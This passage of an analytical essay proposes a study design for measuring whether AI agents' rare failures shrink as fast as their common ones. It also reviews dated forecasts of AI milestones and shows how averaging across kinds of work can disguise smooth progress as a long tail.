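The best study would combine the three highest-ranked indicators. Researchers could collect 10,000 past cases in each of three kinds of work, such as refunds, software changes and customer letters. They would correct the answer keys, keep the cases secret and build a simulation of each workplace. Whenever a leading model came out, they would run it three times on every case. At 50 cents a run (a guess), testing each model would cost $15,000 per kind of work.

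Suppose the starting agent fails on 500 refunds, 100 of which are of types that appear only once. Two clerks would sort the failures independently, which would take each of them about 83 hours at ten minutes per failure. The researchers could then estimate what share of the failures the next model fixes, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for the rare types and five for the rest. That is easily enough to distinguish a model that fixes half of each group from one that fixes half of the common failures and a tenth of the rare ones.

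The testers should decide in advance how to interpret the results. For example, they might count the results after four releases as support for smooth closure if rare types are fixed at least 80% as often as common types and breaks fall in step with failures. If rare types are fixed less than half as often as common ones, that would count as support for a persistent tail, and anything in between would leave the question open. The same runs would also start the longer-term record of how long each additional nine of reliability takes to reach.

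Every three months the researchers should add 1,000 new cases and run both the newest agent and the original one on all the cases, new and old. If only the newest agent does worse on the new cases than on the old ones, its training data may have included the old ones. If both do worse, the work has probably become harder. The main weakness is that the recordings lack answers to questions the customers were never asked, so a simulator has to generate some replies, and these may make unusual customers seem too ordinary.

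### Forecasts with dates

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 2037 among the public.

The date depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure progress. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon was one doubling short of the milestone in early 2026, so a newer model has probably reached it already. On OpenAI's own work, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, nearly five doublings short. OpenAI's agents would reach the milestone in spring 2028 at METR's latest pace, close to the superforecasters' date, or in 2034 at the reconstructed workplace pace.

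In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi gave a chance of somewhat under 50% that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027, a lower estimate than that of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within 6 to 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

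These forecasts are imperfect tests of reliability. Fully automated research in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with a persistent tail in that field, but it would be weaker evidence about refunds, because researchers can repeat failed experiments. If the milestone hadn't arrived by 2029, the cause might be a persistent tail, a shortage of computing power or a pause imposed by governments. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's question can resolve without showing how long agents take to reach 99% or 99.9% reliability, because it only requires 80% success.

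### Separate readings for each kind of work

Averaging over several kinds of work can make smooth progress look like a long tail. Suppose a company gives its agent equal numbers of refunds and customer letters, and the agent starts with a 10% failure rate on both. Refund failures fall tenfold every year and letter failures fall tenfold every four years, so both gaps are closing smoothly. The combined failure rate takes 2.8 years to fall from 10% to 1%, then another four years to fall to 0.1%. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that each tenfold reduction was taking longer than the last.

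The average is also a poor guide to where the company still needs people. After two years, the agent fails on 0.1% of refunds and 3.2% of letters, while the combined rate is 1.6%. A manager who relied on the combined rate would keep checking refunds, which probably no longer need it, and might stop checking letters too early.

OpenAI's agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models. Even "refunds" may be too broad a category if agents fail at different rates on exchanges and ordinary returns. A company using agents should separate kinds of work wherever it could make separate decisions about checking them, as long as each has enough cases to measure.
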